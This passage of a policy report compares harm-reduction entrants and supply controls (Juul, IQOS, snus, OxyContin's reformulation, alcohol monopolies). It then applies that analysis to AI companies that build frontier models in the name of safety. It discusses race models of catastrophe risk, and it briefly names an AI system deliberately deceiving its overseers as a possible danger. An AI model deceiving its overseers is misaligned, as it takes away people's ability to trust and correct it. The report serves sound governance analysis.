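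The authorisation is therefore a judgment about a smaller company selling two flavours under marketing restrictions. It does not vindicate Juul's conduct in 2018, when it sold mango pods to a public that included millions of teenagers. Juul's effects on the market have also outlasted its success. The best-selling e-cigarette in America is now Vuse, from Reynolds American, which also makes Camel and Newport cigarettes.

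### Philip Morris International

Juul had no cigarette sales to protect when it started. Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, could lose more cigarette sales to a safer product than almost any other company. Its main safer product is IQOS, which heats a stick of tobacco without burning it. PMI began selling IQOS in Japan and Italy in 2014 and now says it wants a "smoke-free future" in which it no longer sells cigarettes.

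In 2025 PMI earned about 41% of its roughly $40 billion revenue from smoke-free products and the rest from cigarettes and other tobacco that people burn. Ten years earlier, almost all its revenue came from burned tobacco. PMI still missed the target it gave investors in 2021, which was to earn more than half its revenue from smoke-free products by 2025. Its cigarette sales fell from about 850 billion in 2015 to about 620 billion in 2024, though they rose slightly in that final year.

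The argument for Philip Morris International (PMI) continuing to sell cigarettes is that smokers would buy another company's if it stopped. Its cigarette business also gives it the money to develop alternatives and direct access to the smokers who need them. It has a financial reason to persuade them to switch, because it earns a higher margin on smoke-free products, partly because governments tax heated tobacco less than cigarettes.

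The best evidence that heated tobacco replaces cigarettes comes from Japan. IQOS reached different regions of the country at different times, and *Effect of IQOS introduction on cigarette sales* (Stoklosa et al., 2020) found that cigarette sales in each of 11 regions began to fall substantially when it arrived. A national campaign or tax rise would have affected all the regions at once, so this is much better evidence than a national trend. The researchers worked for or with the American Cancer Society, not the industry. However, Japan effectively bans the sale of nicotine e-cigarettes, so IQOS had little chance to draw people away from vaping there, as it might elsewhere.

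The health benefit is also less certain than for e-cigarettes. A 2022 Cochrane review found that people who switched to heated tobacco took in fewer toxic substances than smokers, but more than people who gave up tobacco. Tobacco companies funded all the trials, none of which tested whether heated tobacco helps smokers quit. In 2020 the FDA let PMI advertise that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but refused to let it claim a lower risk of disease.

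Critics object more to the rest of PMI's business. In 2017, Reuters reported that the company had run a secret campaign to weaken the international treaty on tobacco control. The same year, PMI pledged up to about $1 billion for a new foundation to end smoking, but the World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation. PMI also sells IQOS mainly in richer countries and continues to sell cigarettes in poorer ones. A company in this position can sincerely support harm reduction where it is profitable and still resist higher cigarette taxes elsewhere. PMI's cigarette sales have fallen, but nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened without IQOS, since smoking has been declining in most countries.

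### Snus in Sweden

In 2022 PMI bought Swedish Match, the main producer of snus. Snus is moist ground tobacco that people place under the upper lip, so they take in nicotine without smoke. The EU banned its sale in 1992, but Sweden obtained an exemption when it joined. In the EU's 2023 survey, 8% of Swedes said they smoked, compared with 24% across the EU.

Foulds, Ramström and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of smokeless tobacco (snus) on smoking and public health in Sweden*, argued that snus had helped cause the difference. Between 1976 and 2002, daily smoking among Swedish men fell from about 40% to 15%, while daily snus use rose from about 10% to 23%. Among women, few of whom used snus, smoking fell from about 34% to 20%. Men's smoking fell by 11 percentage points more than women's, close to the 13-point rise in men's snus use.

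Individual histories support this account. In *Role of snus in initiation and cessation of tobacco smoking in Sweden*, Ramström and Foulds (2006) found that 20% of men who had started with snus later became daily smokers, compared with 47% of other men. Smokers who began using snus daily were also much more likely to have stopped smoking.

Opponents such as the American epidemiologist Scott Tomar argue that tobacco policy deserves more of the credit for Sweden's fall in smoking. Sweden raised cigarette taxes, restricted advertising and ran public campaigns, and smoking also fell among women, who rarely used snus. Men's smoking fell faster than women's in other rich countries too, partly because it started higher. People who choose snus over cigarettes may differ from smokers in other ways, and in small trials in the United States and Serbia, few smokers given snus quit long term.

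The uncertainty about cause matters less for the entry test because snus does much less harm than smoking. An expert panel consulted by David Levy and colleagues in 2004 estimated its effect on mortality at 5–9% of that of smoking. If snus caused all of men's extra fall in smoking, the displacement rate would be about 85%. Even if it caused only a fifth of that fall, the rate would be 17%, which would still pass the test. Snus has risks, including in pregnancy, but Swedish men have unusually low death rates from lung cancer.

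The balance of benefit and harm from snus is less favourable today, because new users benefit only if they would otherwise have smoked, and few young Swedes now would. White nicotine pouches, which contain no tobacco leaf, have become popular among young Swedish women, whose smoking rate was already low. A safer product can reduce total harm for decades and then stop doing so once few people use the more harmful one.

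### The reformulation of OxyContin

E-cigarettes and snus gave smokers an extra choice. In August 2010, by contrast, Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a safer version and stopped supplying the old one. OxyContin releases its drug slowly over twelve hours, but people could crush the original pill and snort or inject the whole dose at once. The new pill was hard to crush and turned to gel in water.

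The reformulated OxyContin worked as designed, and many users switched to other drugs. In *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012) surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence and found that the share naming OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36% to 13% within 21 months. Of 103 people interviewed in more depth, 24% had found a way around the new design and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

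Heroin deaths in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2015. Timing alone cannot show that the new pill caused the increase, so two teams of economists looked for places where the pill should have had the most effect.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used a national drug survey to compare states by how common OxyContin misuse was before the 2010 reformulation. The change should have had little effect in states where few people misused the drug. They found that OxyContin misuse fell most in the states where it had been most common, and that heroin deaths rose fastest in the same states, immediately after the reformulation. They also controlled for misuse of other painkillers, in case these states simply had worse opioid problems in general. An earlier version of their paper attributed as much as 80% of the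 rise in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pill. They found less evidence that total overdose deaths changed.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), Evans, Lieber and Power used a statistical method to find the month when each trend changed, without specifying a date in advance. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. These deaths rose more in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easy to get beforehand. The researchers concluded that each prescription-opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

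At about the same time, Florida began closing clinics that had sold painkillers to much of the eastern United States, and Mexican heroin was becoming more plentiful. These changes could explain Alpert and colleagues' results only if their effects were largest in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, just after August 2010. This is possible for part of the rise, so the 80% figure is best read as an upper estimate. But two different methods gave consistent results, so it is hard to doubt that many users moved to heroin.

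The new pill may still have protected people who had not yet started misusing opioids, since it was less attractive to experiment with. In 2013 the FDA accepted that it was harder to abuse and barred generic copies of the original, which also suited Purdue because its patent on the old pill was expiring. But the reformulation left people who were already dependent with the same need for opioids and a more dangerous way to meet it. Juul had the opposite effects, giving existing smokers a way to stop smoking but drawing in new users.

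In a follow-up, *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) found that the damage grew over time. The states most exposed to the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths from illegal fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, and their total overdose deaths also rose. Powell and Pacula think the arrival of so many new customers helped the illegal market expand. If so, the short-run estimate of one heroin death for each death prevented understated the reformulation's harm.

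## Conditions under which supply control reduced harm

Across the cases, harm fell more reliably where six conditions held. The controls covered nearly all of the supply and were backed by law. Buyers could not easily turn to another product or seller. The reformulated OxyContin, for example, saved so few lives largely because Purdue controlled its own pill but not heroin. Whoever controlled the supply earned nothing by selling more. There was a known link from supply to harm, and officials could measure the results in time to correct the policy. The mandate lasted despite changes of government and the state's need for money.

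The evidence is strongest that weak substitutes matter and that large changes in supply affect harm. There is reasonable evidence for the conditions on coverage and a lasting mandate. The evidence on profit and measurable results comes from a handful of cases in which much else changed at once. The ratings below are rough judgements. In the profit column, "partly" usually means that a seller's staff or shareholders gained little or nothing from extra sales, but a treasury or a good cause benefited.

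| Case | Coverage | Weak substitutes | No gain from volume | Known link | Measurable results | Lasting mandate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish rationing, to 1955 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably fell |
| Carlisle's state pubs | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Probably fell |
| Systembolaget | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably lower |
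| Alko since 2018 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Norway's slot machines, removed 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fell |
| Norsk Tipping's online casino | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Quebec's cannabis shops | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| New Zealand's sinking lids | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
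| OxyContin's new pill | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rose later |

Only Norway's removal of its slot machines meets all six conditions. For two years the removal was close to a ban, so hardly anyone could profit from slot machines.

### Substitutes and coverage

The OxyContin case is the best evidence that substitutes matter, because two research teams using different methods both found users moving to heroin. Beer is a smaller-scale example, as total drinking rose far more in Finland in 1969, when grocers began selling medium beer, than in Sweden's 1967 trial, where strong beer largely replaced the medium beer that grocers already sold.

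But the Swedish trial also gives reason to doubt this condition. Strong beer should have made little difference to young people, who could already buy medium beer in the same shops, yet Nilsson found lasting harm to the children of young mothers. The average did not show the effect on this small group. The substitutes that matter are those available to the people most at risk, and sales figures provide little information about them.

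Norway's slot machine ban best supports the coverage condition, because it applied to every private operator and a machine in a shopping centre is hard to hide. Ontario's strike fits the condition less well. It closed shops that sell only a little more than half of the province's alcohol, but still cut alcohol-related emergency visits by about a quarter, so partial coverage can evidently reduce harm substantially.

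Modelling from Finland suggests that purchases abroad could undo a little under a third of the reduction in drinking from a wider state monopoly. *The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems* (Sherk, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) estimated what would happen if Finland moved all drinks above 3.5% alcohol into state shops, as Sweden does. Recorded consumption would fall by 23%, but total consumption would fall by only 16% because people would bring more alcohol home from abroad. This leakage can be greater where alcohol is cheap nearby. On the Finnish islands of Åland, residents buy about 30% of their alcohol on duty-free ferries, according to *Prevalence and gender‐specific correlates of hazardous and binge drinking*.

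Alcohol control can reduce harm in proportion to the share of sales it covers, because the harm builds up drink by drink. If a single uncontrolled seller could do most of the damage, control would have to be nearly complete.

### The link from supply to harm

The best evidence for this link comes from changes in days and hours of sale. Guindon and colleagues describe two meta-analyses. In one, drinking rose by 3.4% with an extra day of sale, the same figure that Babor and colleagues report. In the other, drinking fell by 3.6% when a day was removed. Guindon and colleagues rated the second at low risk of bias and the first at high risk, because it included no assessment of the quality of the studies it combined. Both measured drinking, so linking these changes to harm requires other evidence.

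New outlets matter most where there were hardly any before. In 2017 a beer and wine store opened as a pilot project in Iqaluit, the capital of the Canadian Arctic territory of Nunavut. Spirits sales fell by 12.8%, which the territory's liquor commission presented as a success, but recorded sales of pure alcohol rose by 73.8%, according to *Do individual liquor permit systems help Indigenous communities to manage alcohol?*. Some of the increase probably replaced bootleg alcohol, which the figures don't include.

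Finland's 2018 reform is hard to reconcile with this condition because researchers disagree about whether drinking rose. Washington State is also difficult because injuries increased in cities, but there was no clear rise in harm across the state. *The impacts of policies controlling the spatial availability of take-away alcohol* (Shakory, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies published from 2016 to 2024 and found no association between privatisation and crime or health, though prices had risen. Selling alcohol in petrol-station convenience stores seemed to increase drinking and harm, but selling it in grocery shops did not.

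This is more consistent with Hahn and colleagues' older review than it seems. The largest effects in that review came from places where very few shops had sold wine before, whereas Finland's reform opened only a small share of Alko's sales, and higher prices in Washington counteracted the effect of the new shops. The link is therefore reliable for large changes in how easy and cheap a product is to get, but it can't predict the effect of a small change in a market that is already fairly open. A government that tightens such a market slightly should expect a small benefit that it may never be able to detect.

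### Whether the mandate lasts

Ontario capped the number of cannabis shops for about a year, and any protection the cap gave ended with it. Sweden had the same problem on a larger scale in 1955, when drunkenness offences doubled after alcohol rationing ended. Systembolaget, which took over alcohol sales that year and still runs the shops, is the best example of a mandate that lasted.

The need for revenue can weaken a monopoly by making the state want to increase sales or to sell the monopoly itself. In Pennsylvania, an auction of liquor licences would have raised an estimated $1.1–1.6 billion at once, according to *Alcohol beverage control, privatization and the geographic distribution of alcohol outlets*. Tom Corbett, the governor at the time, also argued that a state that both controls and promotes alcohol has a conflict of interest. He had a point, but private sellers also want higher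 sales and have no duty to restrain them.

Finland shows how a mandate weakens over time. Westermarck, Katainen and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Harm and Evidence*, analysed 224 submissions on the 2018 alcohol law. Health bodies relied on the total consumption model, while industry groups stressed individual responsibility and challenged the evidence. The brewers' federation sent the longest submission, at 78 pages. Westermarck and colleagues think the government sided with industry even though the health bodies had stronger science, but the later dispute over consumption makes the science look less settled. The reform also created new interests. Anttinen, Buri and colleagues (2024), in *Vuoden 2018 alkoholilakiuudistuksen jälkiarviointi*, found that it had benefited grocers somewhat, while their suppliers' margins shrank.

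In June 2026 the Finnish parliament voted 98–77 to loosen its alcohol rules again, as Demokraatti's *Alkosta saa viinaa myös sunnuntaina 5. heinäkuuta alkaen* (2026) reported. Alko may now open every day from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and home delivery of alcohol begins in January 2027.

Yet Finns are drinking less. Vinetur's *Nordic alcohol sales volumes are falling* reports that total consumption fell from 8.9 litres of pure alcohol per person in 2022 to 8.3 in 2024. Recorded consumption fell 4.5% in 2025, the first full year in which grocers could sell drinks of up to 8% alcohol, according to *On-premise and retail consumption of alcoholic beverages in Finland decreased in 2025* (2026). This is the strongest challenge to the idea that weakening a monopoly's mandate leads to more harm. But sales are also falling in Norway, where the monopoly is intact.

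### Profit and feedback

Reformers since the 1860s have argued that sellers should gain nothing from selling more, but no study has isolated the effect of this rule. Carlisle provides the best evidence for it, but too much else changed there at the same time. South Carolina is the best example of what can go wrong without the rule, though its monopoly had several other faults.

Strictly speaking, the condition that nobody gains from higher sales has hardly ever held. In Gothenburg, Carlisle, Quebec and Norway, a treasury or a good cause gained. At best, these systems ensured that the people running the shops did not. Room adds in an EHYT paper that a monopoly is less likely to serve public health if it belongs to the finance ministry. The Nordic countries don't fit this neatly. WHO lists Systembolaget under Sweden's finance ministry, although Stockwell and colleagues placed it under the health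 ministry in 2018. Finland's Alko belongs to the ministry for social affairs and health, yet parliament has weakened its monopoly far more than Sweden has weakened Systembolaget's.

Snus fits the condition even less well. Its makers sold it for profit and wanted to sell more, yet they probably reduced harm because much of what they sold replaced cigarettes. Profiting from higher sales is dangerous when extra sales cause extra harm, but it can help when a much safer product replaces a worse one.

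The Swedish beer trial is the best support for the condition on measurable results, and also its hardest test. Officials stopped the trial early after reports of heavy drinking among young people, but the most serious damage that researchers have found was to unborn children, and it took decades to appear. Finland's 1969 law had a similar delayed effect. Among other changes, it lowered the drinking age from 21 to 18, and Salokangas, in *The long-term effects of increased alcohol availability on mortality*, found that this led to more alcohol-related deaths in the long run among those who were 18 or 19 at the time. A government can use quick measures such as sales and arrests to decide when to stop a policy, but good early figures don't establish that the policy is safe.

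### What public ownership adds

Sherk and colleagues' model of Finland helps separate the effects of state ownership from those of the policies that usually accompany it. The table shows the modelled effects of moving beer, cider and long drinks with between 3.5% and 5.5% alcohol from grocers into state shops operating on Swedish terms.

| Change | Effect on consumption of these drinks |
|---|---|
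| Outlets fall from 5,165 to 251 | −14.4% |
| The cheapest drinks cost 28% more | −8.7% |
| Average prices rise by 6.5% | −3.5% |
| Shorter hours, Monday to Saturday | −5.9% |
| No Sunday sales | −2.1% |

None of the effects in the table come from ownership itself. On these assumptions, a government could get the same result by licensing 251 private shops and setting their hours and prices. The model also leaves out advertising and age checks, and there is some evidence that state shops are better at checking ages. CISUR's *Finnish alcohol policy at the crossroads* notes that Alko commissioned the work, which is a reason for caution about the size of the estimates. But attributing the whole effect to shop numbers, prices and hours hardly favours a monopoly.

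State ownership doesn't guarantee strict rules. WHO reports that Alko, Finland's state alcohol retailer, has increased both its number of shops and their hours by about 50% since the 1990s. It has one shop for every 15,000 Finns, while Sweden's Systembolaget has one for every 23,000 Swedes. Gruenewald notes that US states with monopolies generally also had stricter rules for private sellers, so comparisons between states can overstate how much monopolies reduce harm.

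Ordinary regulation also has a good record. The American drinking age of 21 works without public ownership of the shops, and Gruenewald estimates that it saves up to 1,000 young lives a year. Gapstur and colleagues report that national packages of measures in Thailand, Russia, Estonia and Lithuania also seem to have helped.

Taxes are the main alternative, since they can discourage drinking without closing any shops. *Suomi valitsi toisin kuin Ruotsi* (Numminen, 2026) argues that Finland's reliance on taxes is less contradictory than Sweden's reliance on limiting availability. In the Finnish estimates that Sherk and colleagues use, a 1% price rise cuts purchases of beer by 0.39%, spirits by 0.46% and wine by 0.95%, or roughly 0.5% overall. But matching the 23% fall in recorded consumption would take a price rise of about 45%. Finland's 10% tax rise in 2018 raised prices by less than 5%, so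 the tax would have to roughly double, which would send many more people abroad to buy alcohol. A moderate tax combined with limits on outlets is more realistic than either measure alone.

The remaining argument for state ownership is that it keeps out private sellers who would lobby for looser rules. Ontario's quick retreat from its cap gives this argument some support, but Finland's parliament has repeatedly loosened the rules despite the state monopoly. State ownership probably makes strict rules easier to keep, although the evidence comes from a few countries and no one has measured how much ownership helps.

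### Did the public simply accept restriction?

People in countries with strict rules may drink less because they already disapproved of drinking and so voted for the rules. WHO contrasts the monopoly countries with Denmark, which has no monopoly and some of Europe's heaviest drinking among young people, but this comparison does not rule out that explanation.

The objection is much weaker against studies within one country. Attitudes did not suddenly change in six Swedish counties in February 2000, or in Ontario during an 18-day strike. These cases are good evidence that availability affects behaviour among people with the same attitudes. They can't show that a country could enforce rules that most of its people oppose, and South Carolina's riot suggests that it might not be able to.

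Public support also changes. Trust in Systembolaget rose from 24% in 2004 to 58% in 2022, according to WHO, while support for selling alcohol in grocery shops fell by a similar amount. The monopoly was almost fifty years old in 2004, so it had survived without being widely trusted. Public support helps, but it is not enough to protect a monopoly. In Finland, 55% of people support Alko's role in reducing harm, and parliament has weakened it anyway.

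### What control costs

Sherk and colleagues estimate that Swedish-style rules would save Finland €384 million a year and prevent 834 deaths. They call the losses of convenience and affordability "relatively minor" but didn't measure them. The saving is about €70 per resident, so the losses would outweigh it if the average Finn would pay more than that each year to keep beer in supermarkets. But they counted a death mainly as lost production before the age of 65 and put no value on life itself. Including that value could easily make the benefits larger than the losses again. Guindon and colleagues cite a Canadian model in which ending the provincial monopolies would cost $1.6 billion, and it also left out any benefit to drinkers.

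Sweden reduces the inconvenience of its alcohol monopoly with 467 rural agents, online orders and home delivery. These services make alcohol easier to get, although the monopoly exists partly to limit access.

The burden also falls unevenly. Room notes that the heaviest 15% of drinkers typically drink more than half of the alcohol, so a closed shop mostly inconveniences moderate drinkers. Higher prices are hardest on people with less money. In a University of Helsinki article, the sociologist Anu Katainen observes that Finns debate alcohol rules as if they touched on a basic right, but don't debate a tax on sweets that way. The case for freedom of choice is strong when the only person at risk is an adult who understands the risk, but weaker when drinking endangers people who have no say, such as assault victims and unborn children.

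Personal limits put less of the burden on moderate users. About one in 460 of Norsk Tipping's customers loses more than 10,000 kroner in a typical month, so a cap at that level would affect very few of them. But a personal limit requires the seller to record what each customer buys or loses, and officials can use such a system unfairly when they set a different limit for each person, as they did with Sweden's ration books.

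## The argument for building frontier AI in order to make it safer

An AI company can change its own models but has no power over its rivals' models, just as Purdue could change its own pill but had no power over heroin. A frontier developer builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A safety-focused developer is a frontier developer that gives safety as its reason for building them, whether or not it acts accordingly. Such a company is a harm-reduction entrant, so the case for it depends on what would happen without it.

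### The developers' case

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project came close to AGI first.

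OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years, according to Gioino (2026). Willison (2026) reproduces the 2024 version, a single sentence that no longer mentions safety.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest early version of the argument that safety research needs the most advanced models, and therefore an institution that can build them and puts safety first. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the best.

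Anthropic gave a shorter version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. The company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be at the front. It also sees commercial success as a way to fund frontier research and influence policy and industry norms.

The argument combines four claims:

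- Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company helps to build it.
- The world is safer with this company at the front than with the company that would otherwise be there.
- A company has to be at the front to do the most useful safety research, influence the rules and set norms for the industry.
- The company's presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel these gains.

### Would others build it anyway?

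Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it. He calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He says the method for building it is simple, so if one company declined, others would build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democratic world stopped, he adds, authoritarian countries would carry on.

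Philip Morris International can defend its cigarette sales in much the same way. Philosophers have studied this reasoning for decades. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* considers a scientist who takes a job developing weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover, who judged acts largely by their consequences, did not dismiss this excuse, since refusing the job spares nobody if an equally able replacement is certain. But he thought people were too quick to use it, partly because they forget how their choices affect what others do and treat a small contribution as no contribution.

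Glover's best-known example concerns a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. He concluded that someone who causes a tiny part of a harm is responsible for that fraction of it.

The word "nearly" in Amodei's claim therefore matters. If five companies each bring powerful AI forward by two months, each can truthfully say that withdrawing would delay it by only two months, but together they have brought it forward by ten. Whether a two-month delay matters depends on what people would do with the time.

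Replaceability also cannot justify taking part by itself, because if it makes no difference who builds the technology, having a careful company build it makes no difference either. A safety-focused developer has to claim that without it, AI would advance at nearly the same speed but turn out noticeably more dangerous. Both could be true if investors and engineers are easy to replace and a concern for safety is not. But the same talented people contribute to both speed and safety, so a company exceptional enough to change the outcome has probably also sped up progress.

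Amodei's point about authoritarian countries is harder to answer because American law doesn't bind them. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that a government's treatment of its own people does not show that it threatens others, and that the question should be whether a country is aggressive. This is a fair distinction, though neighbours may worry about a government's large military advantage even if it isn't aggressive today. The greater weakness of Amodei's point is that it supports having some frontier developers in democratic countries but doesn't show that there should be one more.

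Amodei also proposes a way to slow AI development slightly. Democracies could deny authoritarian states advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully under common rules. If this would work, the pace of AI depends partly on policy, and the claim that AI is "coming regardless" is too strong. He says American policymakers have largely rejected even these measures, so his pessimism is mainly about politics.

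### Safer than whom?

The entry test compares the harm a new product adds with the harm of whatever it replaces. It still works for the everyday harms of AI, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. Each bad answer adds to the total harm, so a company with a safer chatbot reduces that total if enough of its users would otherwise have used a worse one.

Catastrophes don't add up in this way, since a single failure could be enough. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27%. If a fourth developer joins with a risk of 2%, the average risk per developer falls from 10% to 8%, but the total risk rises to about 29%, because the fourth adds risk while the first three are still operating.

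The result is different if only the first developer to build very powerful AI can cause the catastrophe, because that developer decides what happens next. If all four developers are equally likely to be first, the total risk is the average of their individual risks. The table compares the two cases.

| What happens | Total risk if any developer can cause a catastrophe | Total risk if only the winner can |
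|---|---|---|
| Three developers, each with a 10% risk | 27% | 10% |
| A fourth joins with a 2% risk and replaces nobody | 29% | 8% |
| The careful developer takes a rival's place | 21% | 7% |
| It joins, and rivals who copy its methods cut their risk to 9% | 26% | 7% |
| It joins, and a faster race raises rivals' risk to 13% | 35% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about safety-focused developers is about whether AI development will have a decisive winner. People who expect one have good reason to want a careful company among the contenders. Others expect many companies to have dangerous systems, or criminals to misuse whichever model has the weakest safeguards, and they should care more about the worst developer than about the average. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make this second situation more likely because their developers cannot withdraw them.

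The numbers are invented, and real failures would not be independent. If the developers use similar methods, they may all fail for the same reason, and a fourth developer would add less risk than it does in the table. But the comparison shows that the total risk depends heavily on how the entrant affects its rivals. In the left-hand column, a newcomer that replaces nobody has to cut each rival's risk from 10% to about 9.4% to offset the risk it adds.

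Displacing a rival AI developer is also hard. Juul could replace a smoker's cigarettes, but an AI company that wins a customer does not stop its rival from building frontier models. The rival keeps its researchers and chips, and it can use the chips that served the lost customer to train its next model. It falls behind only if it loses enough revenue, investment or staff.

Even a safer entrant may not differ enough from its competitors to reduce risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models subsidies to developers, finds that subsidising safety-conscious developers does not reliably improve safety when they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

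### What a company gains from being at the front

Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. Some dangers, such as a system that deliberately deceives its overseers, might appear only in AI with near-human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models, because they use one AI system to supervise another. Researchers need to see how a method behaves as models grow, and if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

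One objection is that researchers could study frontier models without building them. Anthropic answers that ordinary access is not enough, because researchers may need to see a model's internal workings and retrain it. Safety researchers do need that access, but a law could require developers to give it to outsiders. Open-weight models also allow detailed study of systems behind the frontier. The case for owning a frontier model is strongest where no such law exists and the newest models behave in new ways.

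If making AI safe proves practically impossible, Anthropic says its role would be to produce evidence of this and help persuade the world to stop. Its researchers would be well placed to find that evidence, but the company would lose a great deal of money by acting on it. Swedish towns that were funded partly by profits from spirits disliked measures that would have cut drinking. A developer with large revenues and investors has a similar conflict of interest, unless someone with no stake in its sales can make the decision.

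In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes rules that would bind his own company, Anthropic. Qualified third parties would have to test models above a certain amount of computing power for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and the automation of AI research. The government could block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. Amodei argues that evidence from frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made the danger undeniable.

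Alcohol and gambling companies have usually lobbied for looser rules, so it is unusual for a seller to ask for stricter ones. Such a request may carry more weight than the same request from a campaigner, because it goes against the company's immediate interest. The company could still gain if the rules keep out competitors. New Zealand's pubs and Ontario's first cannabis shops had reason to support limits that kept out newcomers, and large AI developers can afford testing more easily than small ones. A threshold based on computing power reduces this problem by exempting small models, but a new company that wants to reach the frontier would still face it.

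### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects caution among teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

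A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose that all n teams have chosen the same safety level, and one considers cutting its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε × 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

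s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also analysed the cases where teams know only their own capability or know every team's. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give for some sample values.

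| Race | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters moderately, full enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters a lot, half the enmity (μ = 6, e = 0.5) | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is in the lower half of the table, where five teams that know only their own capability are safer than two. In this version only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Knowing rivals' capabilities is also dangerous, since a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety.

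In the version where everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but its safety can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of hostility between them. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. A safety-focused developer that leads a fully hostile rival by 0.3 can therefore have a safety level of at most 0.3, which means at least a 70% chance of disaster. With twice the lead, the chance could fall to 40%.

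In this model a leader's good intentions cannot make up for a small lead, which supports Amodei's idea of gaining time and using it to be careful. But the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. If μ is 2, the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. A careful newcomer that does not gain a clear lead therefore probably leaves the leader less room for caution, even if the newcomer never wins.

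Every team in the model has the same attitude to safety, so the model cannot directly compare a careful entrant with a careless one. It also assumes that there is one winner and that caution always slows a team down. If customers or regulators reject unsafe systems, caution could help a team to win.

### Why safety research may not make AI safer

A safety-focused developer also hopes to help by sharing its research, so that even careless rivals can build safer systems. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues studied whether competition would undo this benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model.

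In the model, each level of safety limits how well a developer's system can perform, and accepting more risk raises that limit. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance. Suppose a planned system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a new technique halves it. The developer can build the same system at 5% risk or a more capable one at 10%. If it expects a rival to choose the more capable system, it has a strong reason to do the same. If both do, they have better AI, but the public is no safer.

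Economists call this risk compensation. It is milder with seat belts and bicycle helmets, because people who feel safer take somewhat more risk but usually keep part of the benefit. Competition between AI developers can remove the benefit altogether, because a developer that holds back may lose to one that does not. Developers also have less reason to avoid a disaster because much of the harm would fall on the public.

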